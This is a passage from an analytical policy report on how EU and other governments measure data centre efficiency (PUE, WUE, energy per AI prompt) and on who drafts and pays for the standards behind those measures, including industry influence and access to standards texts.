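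The Commission does not dispute any of this, but it keeps a single scale and provides context alongside it. The label shows the site's cooling degree days, which measure how far and how often the outdoor temperature rose above a level at which buildings need cooling. The accompanying document explains how climate, size and age affect PUE, and why the same WUE matters more in a dry region. The Commission intends the label for comparing data centres in the same area or with similar characteristics, and its March draft kept open the option of adding several scales per indicator after the review.

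A good argument for a single scale is that the grid has to supply the extra electricity for cooling in Seville, even though the operator can't control the weather. A scale adjusted for climate would give both buildings the same class, so an authority deciding where the next one should go would not see that difference. The unadjusted figure is also more useful to a company choosing a site.

But the Commission's answer depends on readers considering the context, and an official or a bank with a rule such as "class B or better" will not. The industry's objection is therefore stronger against fixed limits than against a label. A label that ranks Seville below Stockholm shows a real difference, while a limit set at Stockholm's level could keep data centres out of southern Spain.

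### Minimum performance standards

The Commission's next step after the rating scheme is to set minimum performance standards for data centres. It opened a consultation on them the day it adopted the scheme. The consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027.

In their 2025 report, the Commission's consultants recommended minimum values for PUE, WUE and the share of renewable energy, according to Uptime Institute's analysis. In February 2026, *EU data centers could see key energy performance standards and rating labels* (de Briant, 2026) described a draft Commission report that also included the reuse of waste heat. Uptime Institute thought the proposed values needed further study and expected about two years of debate over the final numbers and the timetable.

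The European Commission has engaged a group of consultancies, led by the Danish firm Viegand Maagøe, to carry out that study, which began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months. One member of the group, Borderstep, also co-wrote the reports behind the rating scheme. This should help with continuity, but it means that some of the same people are building on their own earlier advice. The Commission plans to publish its proposal well before the study ends, and at least a month before the database issues its first label.

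Minimum standards will go through a different procedure from the label. The Commission is preparing a legislative proposal, which Parliament and the Council will be able to amend in detail. This will take longer, but it suits a measure that could close or exclude sites. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity, so governments will be under pressure to set limits that new projects can meet easily. Such limits would mostly affect old sites, which offer the largest savings per megawatt, but improving them can mean rebuilding the cooling system while the servers keep running.

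### Germany, China and the United States

Some governments have already set PUE rules. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, one of the laws the Commission drew on for its rating scheme, dates from November 2023, and China's limits are older. The table gives the main rules as those governments first set them.

| Country | Who must comply | PUE limit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Sites opening from July 2026, with a connected IT load of 300 kW or more | 1.2, within two years of opening |
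| Germany | Older sites of the same size | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 |
| China | Data centres covered by the national standard GB 40879, in effect since November 2022 | 1.5 |
| China | New large sites, under a 2024 government plan | 1.25, or 1.2 in the national computing hubs |
| United States | No federal limit for private data centres | None |

Germany's act goes beyond PUE. New sites must pass on 10% of their energy as reusable heat, rising to 20% for those that open from July 2028, with exceptions where no heating network can take it. Operators must also cover all their electricity use with renewable power from 2027. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to simplify the act and cut it back towards what EU law requires, so these requirements may change. National governments can tighten a measure, or loosen one set by their predecessors, within a year or two.

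Unlike most of the standards described so far, China's GB 40879 is mandatory. It combines a legal maximum with grades, putting sites with a ratio of 1.2 or less in grade 1, those up to 1.3 in grade 2 and those up to 1.5 in grade 3. The government also treats computing power itself as something to standardise. In 2023 it set a national target of more than 300 exaFLOP per second (300 × 10¹⁸ operations) by 2025, although such a total counts idle chips along with busy ones. In 2025 its industry ministry published a plan for common identifiers and rules, so that customers could find and use capacity from different providers. The EU has no comparable measure for the supply of computing power, as distinct from the energy it uses.

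At the end of 2025, the United States had no federal PUE limit and no general duty for private data centres to report their energy and water use. The federal Energy Star programme certifies efficient data centres, but owners choose whether to apply. State policies vary. Illinois attaches environmental conditions to its tax exemption for data centres. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites with a demand of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their load in a grid emergency. In the same year, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required data centres to report their water use.

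Texas regulates how a site affects the grid at critical moments, which an annual average such as PUE cannot show. A site with a PUE of 1.1 that draws full power during a winter storm may strain the grid more than one with a PUE of 1.5 that switches off. The EU label covers grid functions only as a yes-or-no item.

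## Whether the measures capture what matters for AI

PUE doesn't account for the hours when a grid is short of power or for what the servers do with their energy. At a site with a PUE of 1.25 or lower, the servers use at least four-fifths of the total energy.

Defenders of PUE accept this and value the measure for its simplicity. An operator needs only two energy readings and can take both without asking tenants what they are computing. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by outside consultants, calls PUE "simplistic yet measurable". Of the 770 sites in its first year of data, 97% reported total energy use and 96% reported IT energy use. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border-control databases, describes PUE as the most widely used efficiency measure for data centres.

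Critics want to know how much useful work a site gets from each unit of energy. In *EU EED labeling scheme*, Dietrich and Rahkonen (2025) of Uptime Institute asked the Commission to rename the label's "energy efficiency" graphic "power usage effectiveness" (PUE). They cite ISO 50001, the energy management standard, under which efficiency means work delivered per unit of energy. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association that wants PUE on the label, concedes that the figure can hide inefficient use of IT equipment.

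### A site that saves energy and drops a class

Suppose a site uses 10 MW for its IT equipment and 2.4 MW for overhead. The operator installs new servers that do the same work with 8 MW. They give off less heat, so overhead falls to 2.2 MW. The last column of the table shows what happens if the operator instead keeps the old servers and leaves another 2 MW of idle ones switched on.

| | Old servers | New servers | Old servers plus idle ones |
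|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 10 MW | 8 MW | 12 MW |
| Overhead | 2.4 MW | 2.2 MW | 2.6 MW |
| Total | 12.4 MW | 10.2 MW | 14.6 MW |
| PUE | 1.24 | 1.275 | 1.22 |
| EU class | B | C | B |
| Work per unit of energy (old servers = 100) | 100 | 122 | 85 |

The new servers cut total power by 18%, saving the 2.2 MW that the idle servers waste, or about 19,000 MWh a year. But PUE gets worse, because IT power falls by 20% and overhead by only 8%. On the European Commission's scale, the site drops from class B to class C. To stay in class B, the operator would have to cut overhead to 2 MW, which could mean replacing cooling equipment that works well.

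While AI chips are scarce, an operator that frees 2 MW will probably use it to run more servers. IT power then returns to 10 MW and PUE to 1.24, and the site does 25% more work than before. The site may lose its class only temporarily, though PUE does not measure the extra work. The problem lasts longer at sites whose customers need no more capacity, and it matters more where the law limits PUE. Under Germany's act as first passed, a site with a PUE of 1.29 in 2030 could exceed the legal limit by installing more efficient servers.

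### Measures of work per unit of energy

Engineers have been trying to measure the work itself for years, and several methods exist.

| Measure | Who wrote it | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| SERT | SPEC | A server's speed and power on small test programs |
| ISO/IEC 21836 | ISO/IEC | The same, since it relies on SERT |
| ITEEsv (ISO/IEC 30134-4) | ISO/IEC | Maximum performance and maximum power of all the servers in a site |
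| ISO/IEC 23544 | ISO/IEC | The work and energy of an application platform |
| Tokens per joule | No single author | Tokens produced and energy used, on an agreed model |
| AI Energy Score | Luccioni and Gamazaychikov | The energy AI chips use when a given model does a fixed task |

SERT is the most established of these. According to SDIA's *IT Hardware Utilisation Efficiency*, it underlies EN 303 470, the server standard from the European telecoms standards body ETSI. It is convenient because a laboratory can test one server and apply the score to every identical machine. A site operator then needs only a list of its equipment and doesn't have to interrupt customers' work.

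ITEEsv combines such scores for a whole site:

ITEEsv = combined maximum performance of the servers ÷ their combined maximum power

Because both terms are maximums, a hall of efficient servers scores well even when the servers are idle. The companion measure ITEUsv shows how busy the processors are, so a reader needs both. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 39 also wrote ISO/IEC 23544, on "application platform energy effectiveness", which, as its title suggests, comes closer to measuring the work that users want.

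Tokens per joule applies the idea to language models:

tokens per joule = tokens per second ÷ power in watts

If the site in the example served 5 million tokens per second, the new servers would raise its score from 0.40 to 0.49 tokens per joule, counting all the site's power. This measure correctly reflects the improvement, but sites can be compared fairly only if they run the same model, since a small model produces more tokens per joule than a large one.

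Tokens per joule also doesn't measure how much energy a model needs to answer a question. Suppose one model produces 0.5 tokens per joule and answers a question in 300 tokens, using 600 joules. Another produces one token per joule but needs 3,000 tokens to reason through the same question, using 3,000 joules. The second model scores twice as well but uses five times the energy. A fair comparison has to fix the task and the quality of the answer, as *MLPerf Power* does by metering MLPerf tests. For training, it also has to account for failures. At the 82% goodput in the earlier example, each useful token takes about 22% more energy than a test on a healthy cluster would show, if the machines draw the same power throughout.

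SERT compares servers by running the same set of programs on each. AI Energy Score instead compares models, running them all on Nvidia's H100 chip and giving each a star rating. This helps a developer choose a model, but it cannot be used to rate a data centre.

### Why older server tests suit AI chips badly

On a server with eight AI chips, SERT's programs would leave the most power-hungry parts with nothing to do.

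Extending the test is harder than adding a program for the AI chip. DIGITALEUROPE explains that in an ordinary server the processor usually limits the speed, so a faster processor gives faster results. An AI chip calculates so quickly that it often waits for data from memory or other chips. When running a language model, it also goes from a phase of heavy calculation to one in which it mostly moves data. A test of raw arithmetic covers only part of this work.

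The Commission's consultants had considered a measure called total processing performance, which starts from a chip's theoretical peak. DIGITALEUROPE objects that AI chips in production often reach only 35% to 45% of their peak. The objection is sound, because two sites with the same chips would get the same score even if one reached 45% of peak and the other 35%, in which case the first would do 29% more work. It doesn't apply to tests that run a whole model across many chips, as MLPerf does, because their results include the time the chips spend waiting for data.

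Uptime Institute (2025) warns operators not to add together capacity figures for ordinary servers and AI servers, because the figures are not comparable. Some operators use SERT for their ordinary servers, while others use a different SPEC test. A site that rents out both kinds of server would need at least two scores, and the label would need a rule about which test produced each.

### Energy per prompt

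A company that runs both the model and the data centre can measure its own service instead of running test programs. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements for text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025.

They listed every model that Gemini used, including the small ones that sort and route prompts, and matched each to the machines running it. They then read the power supplies of those machines, recorded how long each sat idle, and added the overhead using the PUE of each campus. Finally, they divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer:

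energy per prompt = (machine power × time allocated × PUE, summed over all machines) ÷ number of prompts

The result was 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for the median prompt. A narrower method, meant to resemble earlier benchmarks, gave 0.10 Wh. It counts only active AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The table breaks down both figures in Wh.

| | Most efficient tenth of data centres | All data centres |
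|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The narrow figure is lower because it counts only the chips, which removes 0.07 Wh, and only the best sites, which removes another 0.07 Wh. A provider could publish either figure and truthfully describe it as the energy its AI uses per prompt.

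Even the full figure excludes training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres, and Google treats the energy used by the network inside them as negligible. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that serves the middle prompt, and reports that model's average, which is not strictly the median of individual prompts. A request to analyse a long document may use many times more energy. All the authors work for Google, and they do not publish the number of prompts behind the result.

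Their water figure also depends on a boundary. They report 0.26 millilitres per prompt, using the ISO/IEC version of WUE. Google returns about 20% of the water it takes in, so a formula based on intake, like the EU's, would give about 0.33 millilitres.

The study's best evidence against relying on PUE is that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, and almost none of that fall could have appeared in PUE. The fall implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Google's average PUE was 1.09, so removing all overhead would have saved about 8%. Some of the fall may only mean that a smaller model now serves the median prompt, since they list small models among the causes, but PUE would not capture that change either.

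Other figures from 2025 vary more widely. Elsworth and colleagues review several, including an assessment by the French developer Mistral, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in a blog post. They also compare results from AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY, a benchmark designed to imitate a working service.

| Source | Method | What it covers | Result |
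|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | Not explained | "Average" ChatGPT prompt | 0.34 Wh |
| Epoch AI | Estimate from chip specifications and an assumed model size | Typical ChatGPT prompt | 0.3 Wh |
| Mistral | Life-cycle assessment with the French environment agency | One 400-token reply from Mistral Large 2 | 45 millilitres of water, 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent |
| AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY | Metered AI chips | Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters | About 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh |

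In the last row, the two benchmarks measured the same model, but their results differed by a factor of six. A likely reason is that AI Energy Score gives the chip one request at a time, while a working service handles many together and spreads the energy among them. Sending one request at a time makes the test easy to repeat, but few large services run that way.

The parts left out of a chip-only measurement matter less than how busy the chips are. AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server and applying a PUE of 1.2, which multiplies the chip figure by 1.56. Google's data give a factor of about 1.7, and *MIT Technology Review* doubled ML.ENERGY's figures. These corrections are within 30% of one another. A common rule on how busy the chips should be would help much more than one on which parts to count.

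In Nvidia's 2026 results on MLPerf Endpoints, Vera Rubin produced 0.41 tokens per joule. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take about 0.27 Wh, which is close to the figures from Google and OpenAI. At the GB300's 0.037 tokens per joule, the same answer would take about 3 Wh. These figures are based on provisioned power, and each describes one chosen operating point, so they are weak evidence about any real service. They do show that the energy used per answer can vary widely while the building's PUE stays the same.

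### IT efficiency and the EU label

The EU nearly put a measure of computing on its label. The version that consultants presented in June 2025 listed the total work capacity of a site's ordinary servers and AI servers, along with its storage. Uptime Institute welcomed this as a start but pointed out, in Uptime Institute's *EU plans introduction of rating system* (2025), that capacity is not use. It proposed adding two simpler indicators:

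- the share of servers that run at less than 10% of their capacity on average
- the share with a power-saving mode called C6 switched on, which cuts power to idle parts of the processor.

Dietrich and Rahkonen wanted the IT figures to be voluntary through the 2027 operating year and mandatory from 2028. The consultants' final report kept an "ICT performance" section but left it voluntary, according to *EU label and performance value proposals move ahead* (Dietrich, 2025). The Commission's March 2026 draft dropped the section. Uptime Institute called the simplified label broadly acceptable to operators but criticised it for not addressing "IT infrastructure efficiency".

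The European Commission gave only general reasons for its choice of indicators. It chose them from data that operators already report, to avoid adding any burden, and it wanted to protect trade secrets.

Timing probably mattered too. Dietrich (2026) estimated in *Final action on EED rating/label expected on June 10, 2026* that the consultants' full label needed up to 20 indicators that the EU database did not collect, and that major changes would delay the first labels until 2027 or 2028. The simpler label is not due until August 2027 either.

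Operators already have to report server and storage capacity, so the Commission's rule about existing data does not fully explain the omission. However, few operators can report capacity well. The duty covers only equipment installed since 6 June 2024, according to EUDCA. Colocation sites, where tenants own the servers, make up 54% of the sites in the first year's data. Two colocation operators told Uptime Institute that they had received capacity figures from fewer than 5% of their tenants and could not check the ones they got. A public label based on such figures would have been very unreliable.

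*A Rating Scheme for Data Centres* (2025), from the industry's Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, attributes the lack of a standard measure of IT productivity to the complexity of the problem, the variety of computing inside a single building and the speed of change. The first two reasons are good arguments against a single score for every site, but they are weaker for a building that only runs language models. Many of the largest new sites are meant mainly for AI.

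DIGITALEUROPE has become more cautious about IT measures. Its *Proposal for the draft EU sustainability rating scheme for data centres* (March 2025) suggested a scheme with both building and IT measures from May 2027. By December, the association wanted no new IT measure on the label before 2030, when it expects standards to be ready. It says it still supports IT indicators in principle and would begin with ordinary servers and storage. Its technical case against a peak-performance score for AI chips is sound, although a delay would clearly suit operators.

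Leaving AI chips off the first label was therefore reasonable, but leaving out every IT indicator is harder to defend, since a company that owns its servers can log how many run below 10% utilisation without a new benchmark. Using Uptime Institute's two indicators would save energy in many data centres, mostly by identifying neglected office servers. They would reveal little about a training cluster, because an AI chip can look busy all day while it waits for data, and C6 is a setting for ordinary processors.

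### What would settle the question

Nobody has yet collected the data across many sites needed to judge whether a work-based measure is practical. The Commission may consider IT indicators when it first reviews the label in about two years, so there is time for a trial.

The trial should test whether server owners will report. Dietrich and Rahkonen propose moving the reporting duty from colocation operators to these owners, and changing the database so that they can file directly. If most owners then supplied usable figures, the poor response so far would look like a fault in the reporting rules, but if they still refused, no formula would help. Uptime Institute thought in June 2025 that making even the existing database reliable could take two to three years.

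Engineers would also have to run several tasks on the same servers, with meters on the whole system. A small language model, a large one and a training job would be a reasonable start. If the servers ranked in roughly the same order on every task, one score for AI equipment could work. Otherwise, a label would need several scores or would have to name the task.

Testing whether a benchmark predicts real use is harder. A few operators could give an independent body a year of metered energy and token counts from clusters that had also run the benchmark, so that it could compare the two. Google has shown that a large company can collect such data from a live service. The comparison would also have to cover rented clusters, where chips sit idle between customers and jobs fail.

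Even if a benchmark score passed all these checks, software updates could make it outdated. Updates nearly tripled the GB300's speed on one MLPerf test, and if energy per token changed nearly as much during the trial, a laboratory score would be out of date before the annual label expired. The better measure would then be energy per token metered in production, over the same 12 months as PUE, and reported separately for each type of model, although only the companies running the models could supply it.

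## Who takes part in drafting, and what outsiders can see

Many of the people who write the measures for computing services work for companies that sell those services. Critics call the drafting closed and the standards bodies call it open, but they often mean different things by "open". A body can let anyone join but keep its drafts and votes private, or publish its drafts and then charge for the finished text.

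MLCommons publishes its benchmark rules for free but never discloses how submitters voted on a disputed entry. ISO charges for its PUE standard, but a company of any size can ask its national standards body for a place in the group that drafts it. The table compares eight bodies, including NIST, the US government's measurement agency.

| Body | Who takes part, and the price | Who is named | Drafts and votes | Finished text | How to object |
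|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Experts appointed by national bodies, whose fees vary | Member countries | Mostly members only | For sale | National bodies can appeal |
| CEN-CENELEC | Experts appointed by national bodies, whose fees vary | No public list of experts | One public enquiry; working papers closed | For sale, except some standards with legal force | Governments and the European Parliament can challenge a standard cited under EU law |
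| ITU-T | Governments; companies for a yearly fee | Member organisations | Mostly members only | Free | A comment of substance reopens a draft |
| MLCommons | Free for individuals, up to $90,000 a year for companies | Members, group chairs, companies with published results | Rules and code public; votes on disputed results secret | Free | Members can object, even after publication |
| SPEC | Organisations that pay dues | Member organisations | Confidential | Rules free, software for a fee | Steering committee hears appeals |
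| Uptime Institute | The company; site owners have advised it | The company | The company decides | Free after accepting an agreement | Write to the company |
| European Commission | Officials and consultants; anyone can comment free | Most of those who comment | Drafts public | Free | Ombudsman or the courts |
| NIST | Agency staff; anyone can comment free | Usually the authors | Drafts public, no ballot | Free | Ask the agency for a correction |

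### What a seat costs

MLCommons has the highest published membership fee. According to its *Get Involved* page, a company with 500 or more employees pays $90,000 to join and another $90,000 a year, so its first year costs $180,000. Companies with 10 to 499 employees pay a fifth of that. An older MLCommons page, *Join Our Community*, gave the large-company rate as $75,000. Academics join free and get a vote after six months.

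A government agency with 500 staff pays the same $90,000 as a large chip maker but has no vote. It could instead become an affiliate and follow the training, inference and power groups, but affiliates may only listen. A regulator that wanted a say in how MLPerf measures power would probably do best to find a professor willing to argue for its views.

SPEC charges much less. SPEC's *Joining the International Standards Group (ISG)* puts annual dues at $5,000 for the group that develops SERT, the server test that EU law relies on. Staff time may cost members more than the dues. Under the policies that SPEC (2024) sets for another of its divisions, the Open Systems Group, a member keeps its committee vote only by working on the benchmark. SPEC recommends at least 48 hours a month, nearly a third of a full-time job, and a member that misses two meetings in a row loses its vote until it has attended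 two more. The rule ensures that voters know the code, but it also favours companies that can spare an engineer.

American export policy affects membership too. MLCommons lets organisations on the US government's Entity List, a trade blacklist, join only its open projects, which do not include the training and inference groups. Huawei, which makes AI chips, is on that list. SPEC has dropped its own restriction on companies on the list for work on SERT.

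Experts need a nomination to get a seat at CEN and CENELEC. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport appeals for more experts for the working group he runs and tells volunteers to ask their national standards body. A company with offices in several countries can ask several national bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous expert on people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions at a meeting and turned out to "have the same line manager". A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described a similar case on the record.

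EU law gives four organisations the right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. In a February 2026 reply, the European Commission lists average annual grants to them totalling about €4.2 million for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. One of the four, Small Business Standards, can have influence without a vote because it chairs the working group that drafts several of the main AI standards.

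### What outsiders can follow

CEN and CENELEC open each full draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The two organisations keep their working papers internal before and after the enquiry. They do not publish a list of the experts, and the European Commission says it does not know who employs them. Commission officials can log in to the committee's online platform, but it shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national body that appointed them.

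The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation, but the Commission's fuller quotation shows that the ban applies to passing on information from outside the official minutes without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory's report leaves out that limit, which makes the rule look broader than it is. The rule resembles the usual one for an off-the-record meeting, and it would not stop CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of names themselves.

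JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the EU's AI Act, has been more open than most. It has a website, a progress chart and a public newsletter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates the newsletter, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can learn from these sources which standards are under way, but not who asked for which wording.

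SPEC treats meetings, unfinished benchmarks and results under review as confidential because, it says, engineers from rival companies need to speak frankly. But it opens its annual meeting to the press and to anyone with a legitimate interest.

MLCommons lets submitters, but not outsiders, see how each submitter votes on disputes, and the decisions do not set precedents. If a dispute exposes a gap in the rules, the group has to change the public text, so outsiders can see the new rule but not the case that prompted it.

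### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory made the best-known recent count. CEN and CENELEC had not answered its request for a list of JTC 21's members, so it searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as involved. It found 143 people in total. For comparison, it looked at three national AI committees that publish their members and cited a 2004 study of ISO.

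| Committee | People counted | Companies and consultancies | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (EU) | 143 | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| France | Not given | Over half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | Over half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Not given |
| ISO standards, 2004 study | Not given | About half | Under 10% | 3% |

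The JTC 21 figure is based on what people say about themselves online. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts, so the count covers at most about 70% of them. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect that some kinds of members are more likely than others to mention their seat. That seems optimistic, since a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from mentioning a seat than a civil servant does.

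A second count suggests the opposite. In March 2025 a task group inside JTC 21 sent its experts a questionnaire. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. Yet two months earlier, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission had accepted that industry was still the majority. The Commission does not say how many experts replied, and outsiders cannot access the platform that holds the results.

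The two counts may differ only in how they label consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies and 65 others. If just seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, most of the 143 people would count as outside industry. This assumes that the 29 people in none of its published categories were officials or similar. Neither count shows whom the consultants were working for.

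A headcount also shows little about who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards. If those five all work for one side, the other members may have little influence until the vote.

Academic work has mostly dealt with the same AI committee. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* explains that the committee's make-up matters because, although companies may ignore a European standard, following it brings a legal presumption that they comply with the law, which most firms cannot do without.

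Nobody has published a comparable count for the committees that write standards for computing capacity. ISO/IEC's subcommittee for data centres, which is responsible for the PUE and WUE standards, reports how many countries belong to it and that more than 20 sent delegations to each of its last two annual meetings, but it does not break its experts down by employer. The committee that wrote the cloud SLA standards does not provide that breakdown either. Industry may well be at least as strongly represented on these committees as on JTC 21, but this is a guess based on the unusual interest that AI standards have attracted from campaigners.

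### Paying to read the law

A price of 159 Swiss francs is negligible for a data centre operator but more of an obstacle for a resident or local reporter who wants to check how a nearby site calculated its PUE. The EU regulation is free to read, but for the measuring method it refers to a standard that must be bought.

The main court case on this problem arose from a 2018 request by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, for copies of four European standards that support EU rules on toy safety and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The European Commission refused because the standards were under copyright and CEN's members sell them. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in July 2021, and the two groups appealed to the Court of Justice. Their aim, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Medina* (2023), is to make the law freely accessible.

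Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know won their case against the Commission in March 2024 (*Public.Resource.Org en Right to Know v Commissie*, CJEU, 2024). EU institutions may withhold a document if releasing it would harm somebody's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, so the case depended on whether there was one. The Court had already held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from a European standards body and then cites in the EU's Official Journal, are part of EU law. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is presumed lawful. If such a standard has legal effects, the principle that people must be able to read the law applies to it too. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the Court found that the Commission should have recognised an overriding interest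 that came from the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance.

The Court did not abolish copyright in standards. CEN and CENELEC headlined their response "Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question", according to the encyclopedia entry *Malamud decision*. A legal study, *Harmonized Standards in the Public Domain?*, argues that the Court still went too far. It treats the standards as private documents that the Commission happens to hold, and argues that the Court stretched the idea of an overriding interest beyond its earlier case law.

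The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once they have legal effect, which it dates from their citation in the Official Journal. It argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes and agendas because they have no legal effect, and that it must refuse to release them because doing so would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. Her November decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to press the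 standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one that has governed European standards since 2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that it is meant to speed up the work and give smaller companies more representation. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technology, reports that it should open the system to more of those affected. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which works on open standards.

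It is unclear whether the 2024 ruling covers the European standard for PUE, EN 50600-4-2. The Commission says its duty to provide access applies to standards that are cited in the Official Journal and give a presumption of compliance. EN 50600-4-2 instead gets its role from the 2024 regulation on data centres, which names it as the way to measure PUE. The effect on operators is at least as strong, since reporting is compulsory, but the regulation also accepts an equivalent method, so no operator strictly has to buy the standard. Someone could test whether the ruling applies by asking the Commission for a copy. Even if the request succeeded, a reader in Canada would still need the ISO/IEC version.

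### Who should pay instead

Standards bodies reply that sales fund the secretariats that organise ballots, edit drafts and keep old standards up to date. If the texts with legal force became free, somebody else would have to cover those costs. The Commission says it would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model before asking for more disclosure.

The argument is partly fair, but sales do not pay for most of the drafting. Experts usually cover their own travel and hotels, and their employers pay for their time. Sales support the organisation around them.

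MLCommons offers one alternative by charging participants instead of readers. Its members pay up to $90,000 a year, so it can publish its rules for free. This is better for a student who only wants to know how a benchmark works, but a campaign group concerned about water use may be better served by a standard that costs 159 francs and a seat at a national body. Public money could keep the price of reading and of taking part low, and the EU already pays for some participants. Governments that write a standard into law have the strongest reason to pay for its publication, since they saved themselves the work of drafting it.

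### Does an industry majority distort the measure?

Counting the participants in a drafting group shows who had the opportunity to skew a measure. To show that someone did, a critic would need evidence that the measure differs from a sensible alternative in a way that favors the drafters, and some sign that those drafters caused the difference.

The best-documented case is ISO/IEC 42001, which tells organisations how to set up and run a management system for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a Microsoft employee edited the standard at ISO/IEC and then became editor of the related European project. It also reports that large American companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt the standard for the AI Act. The Commission found the standard unsuitable. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights.

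So a regulator that did not help write the text found a serious defect in it, at least for that purpose. This is decent evidence that an industry-led committee can produce a standard too weak to support a law, but weaker evidence of intent, because the committee designed the standard before the Act existed. JTC 21, which also has a large industry contingent, also declined to adopt the whole text and reviewed it line by line, although the argument delayed work on quality management for more than a year.

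A smaller example, from data centres, is a late change to the PUE standard that made monthly reporting recommended instead of required. The change suits operators, but outsiders cannot see who asked for it, and a delegate from a country with many small sites could have done so in good faith.

A majority matters less when its members want different things, as rival chip makers do when they write a speed test. An Nvidia employee chaired MLCommons' power group until April 2024 (Kanter, 2024, *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*), yet MLCommons still strictly bans efficiency claims based on a chip's rated power. SPEC has a safeguard that MLPerf lacks: the main reviewer of a result should not be a supplier of technology that affected the score.

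The same companies have a common interest in not having to publish unflattering numbers. Power measurement in MLPerf and monthly PUE reporting are optional. That may be innocent, since metering a large cluster is hard and reporting costs money, but it is also what one would expect if rivals checked each other's formulas closely and demanded little disclosure from anyone. Critics would do better to examine what the committees leave optional than how the metrics are calculated.

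Companies can influence what outsiders see even when a government drafts the rules. The European Commission's 2024 regulation on data centres contains a confidentiality clause copied from a Microsoft submission.

### Records that would settle it

Much of the evidence a researcher would need already exists. An ISO/IEC subcommittee has to respond to every comment on a committee draft, so somebody holds a log of who asked for what and how the subcommittee responded. The researcher would also need the successive drafts, each country's vote, and every expert's employer, plus the client's name if the expert is a consultant.

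The revision of the WUE standard would be a good place to start, because its drafters have to choose between two formulas. The researcher could mark whether each proposed change would lower the reported figures or loosen the reporting requirements, then compare how often such changes are adopted when operators propose them and when others do. Recalculating WUE for a few dozen sites under the old and new wording would show whether the adopted changes made any practical difference. A fair test would need several standards, because a single one has a limited number of disputed points.

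Standards bodies can object that publicity would make experts less candid, and that publishing a late draft would cost them sales because it is close to the finished text. Publishing only after the standard is out would meet most of the first objection. The second has some force for drafts but almost none for a list of names, because nobody buys one. The Commission also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let these companies take part, but their names could still be published.

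Parliament and the member states could write such a duty into the new standardisation regulation, but it would bind only the European bodies. The European WUE standard takes its text from ISO/IEC.

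## Whether each data centre's figures should be public

Residents cannot find out from the European Commission how much water their nearest data centre uses, even if the operator has reported it, because the 2024 regulation keeps the figure confidential. The confidentiality clause is the best-documented case of industry influence on a rule for measuring computing capacity, because anyone can compare the draft law, the industry's proposed wording and the final text.

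### How the clause entered the law

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to publish energy figures for each data centre, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. But the public can see only aggregated totals and averages in the EU database.

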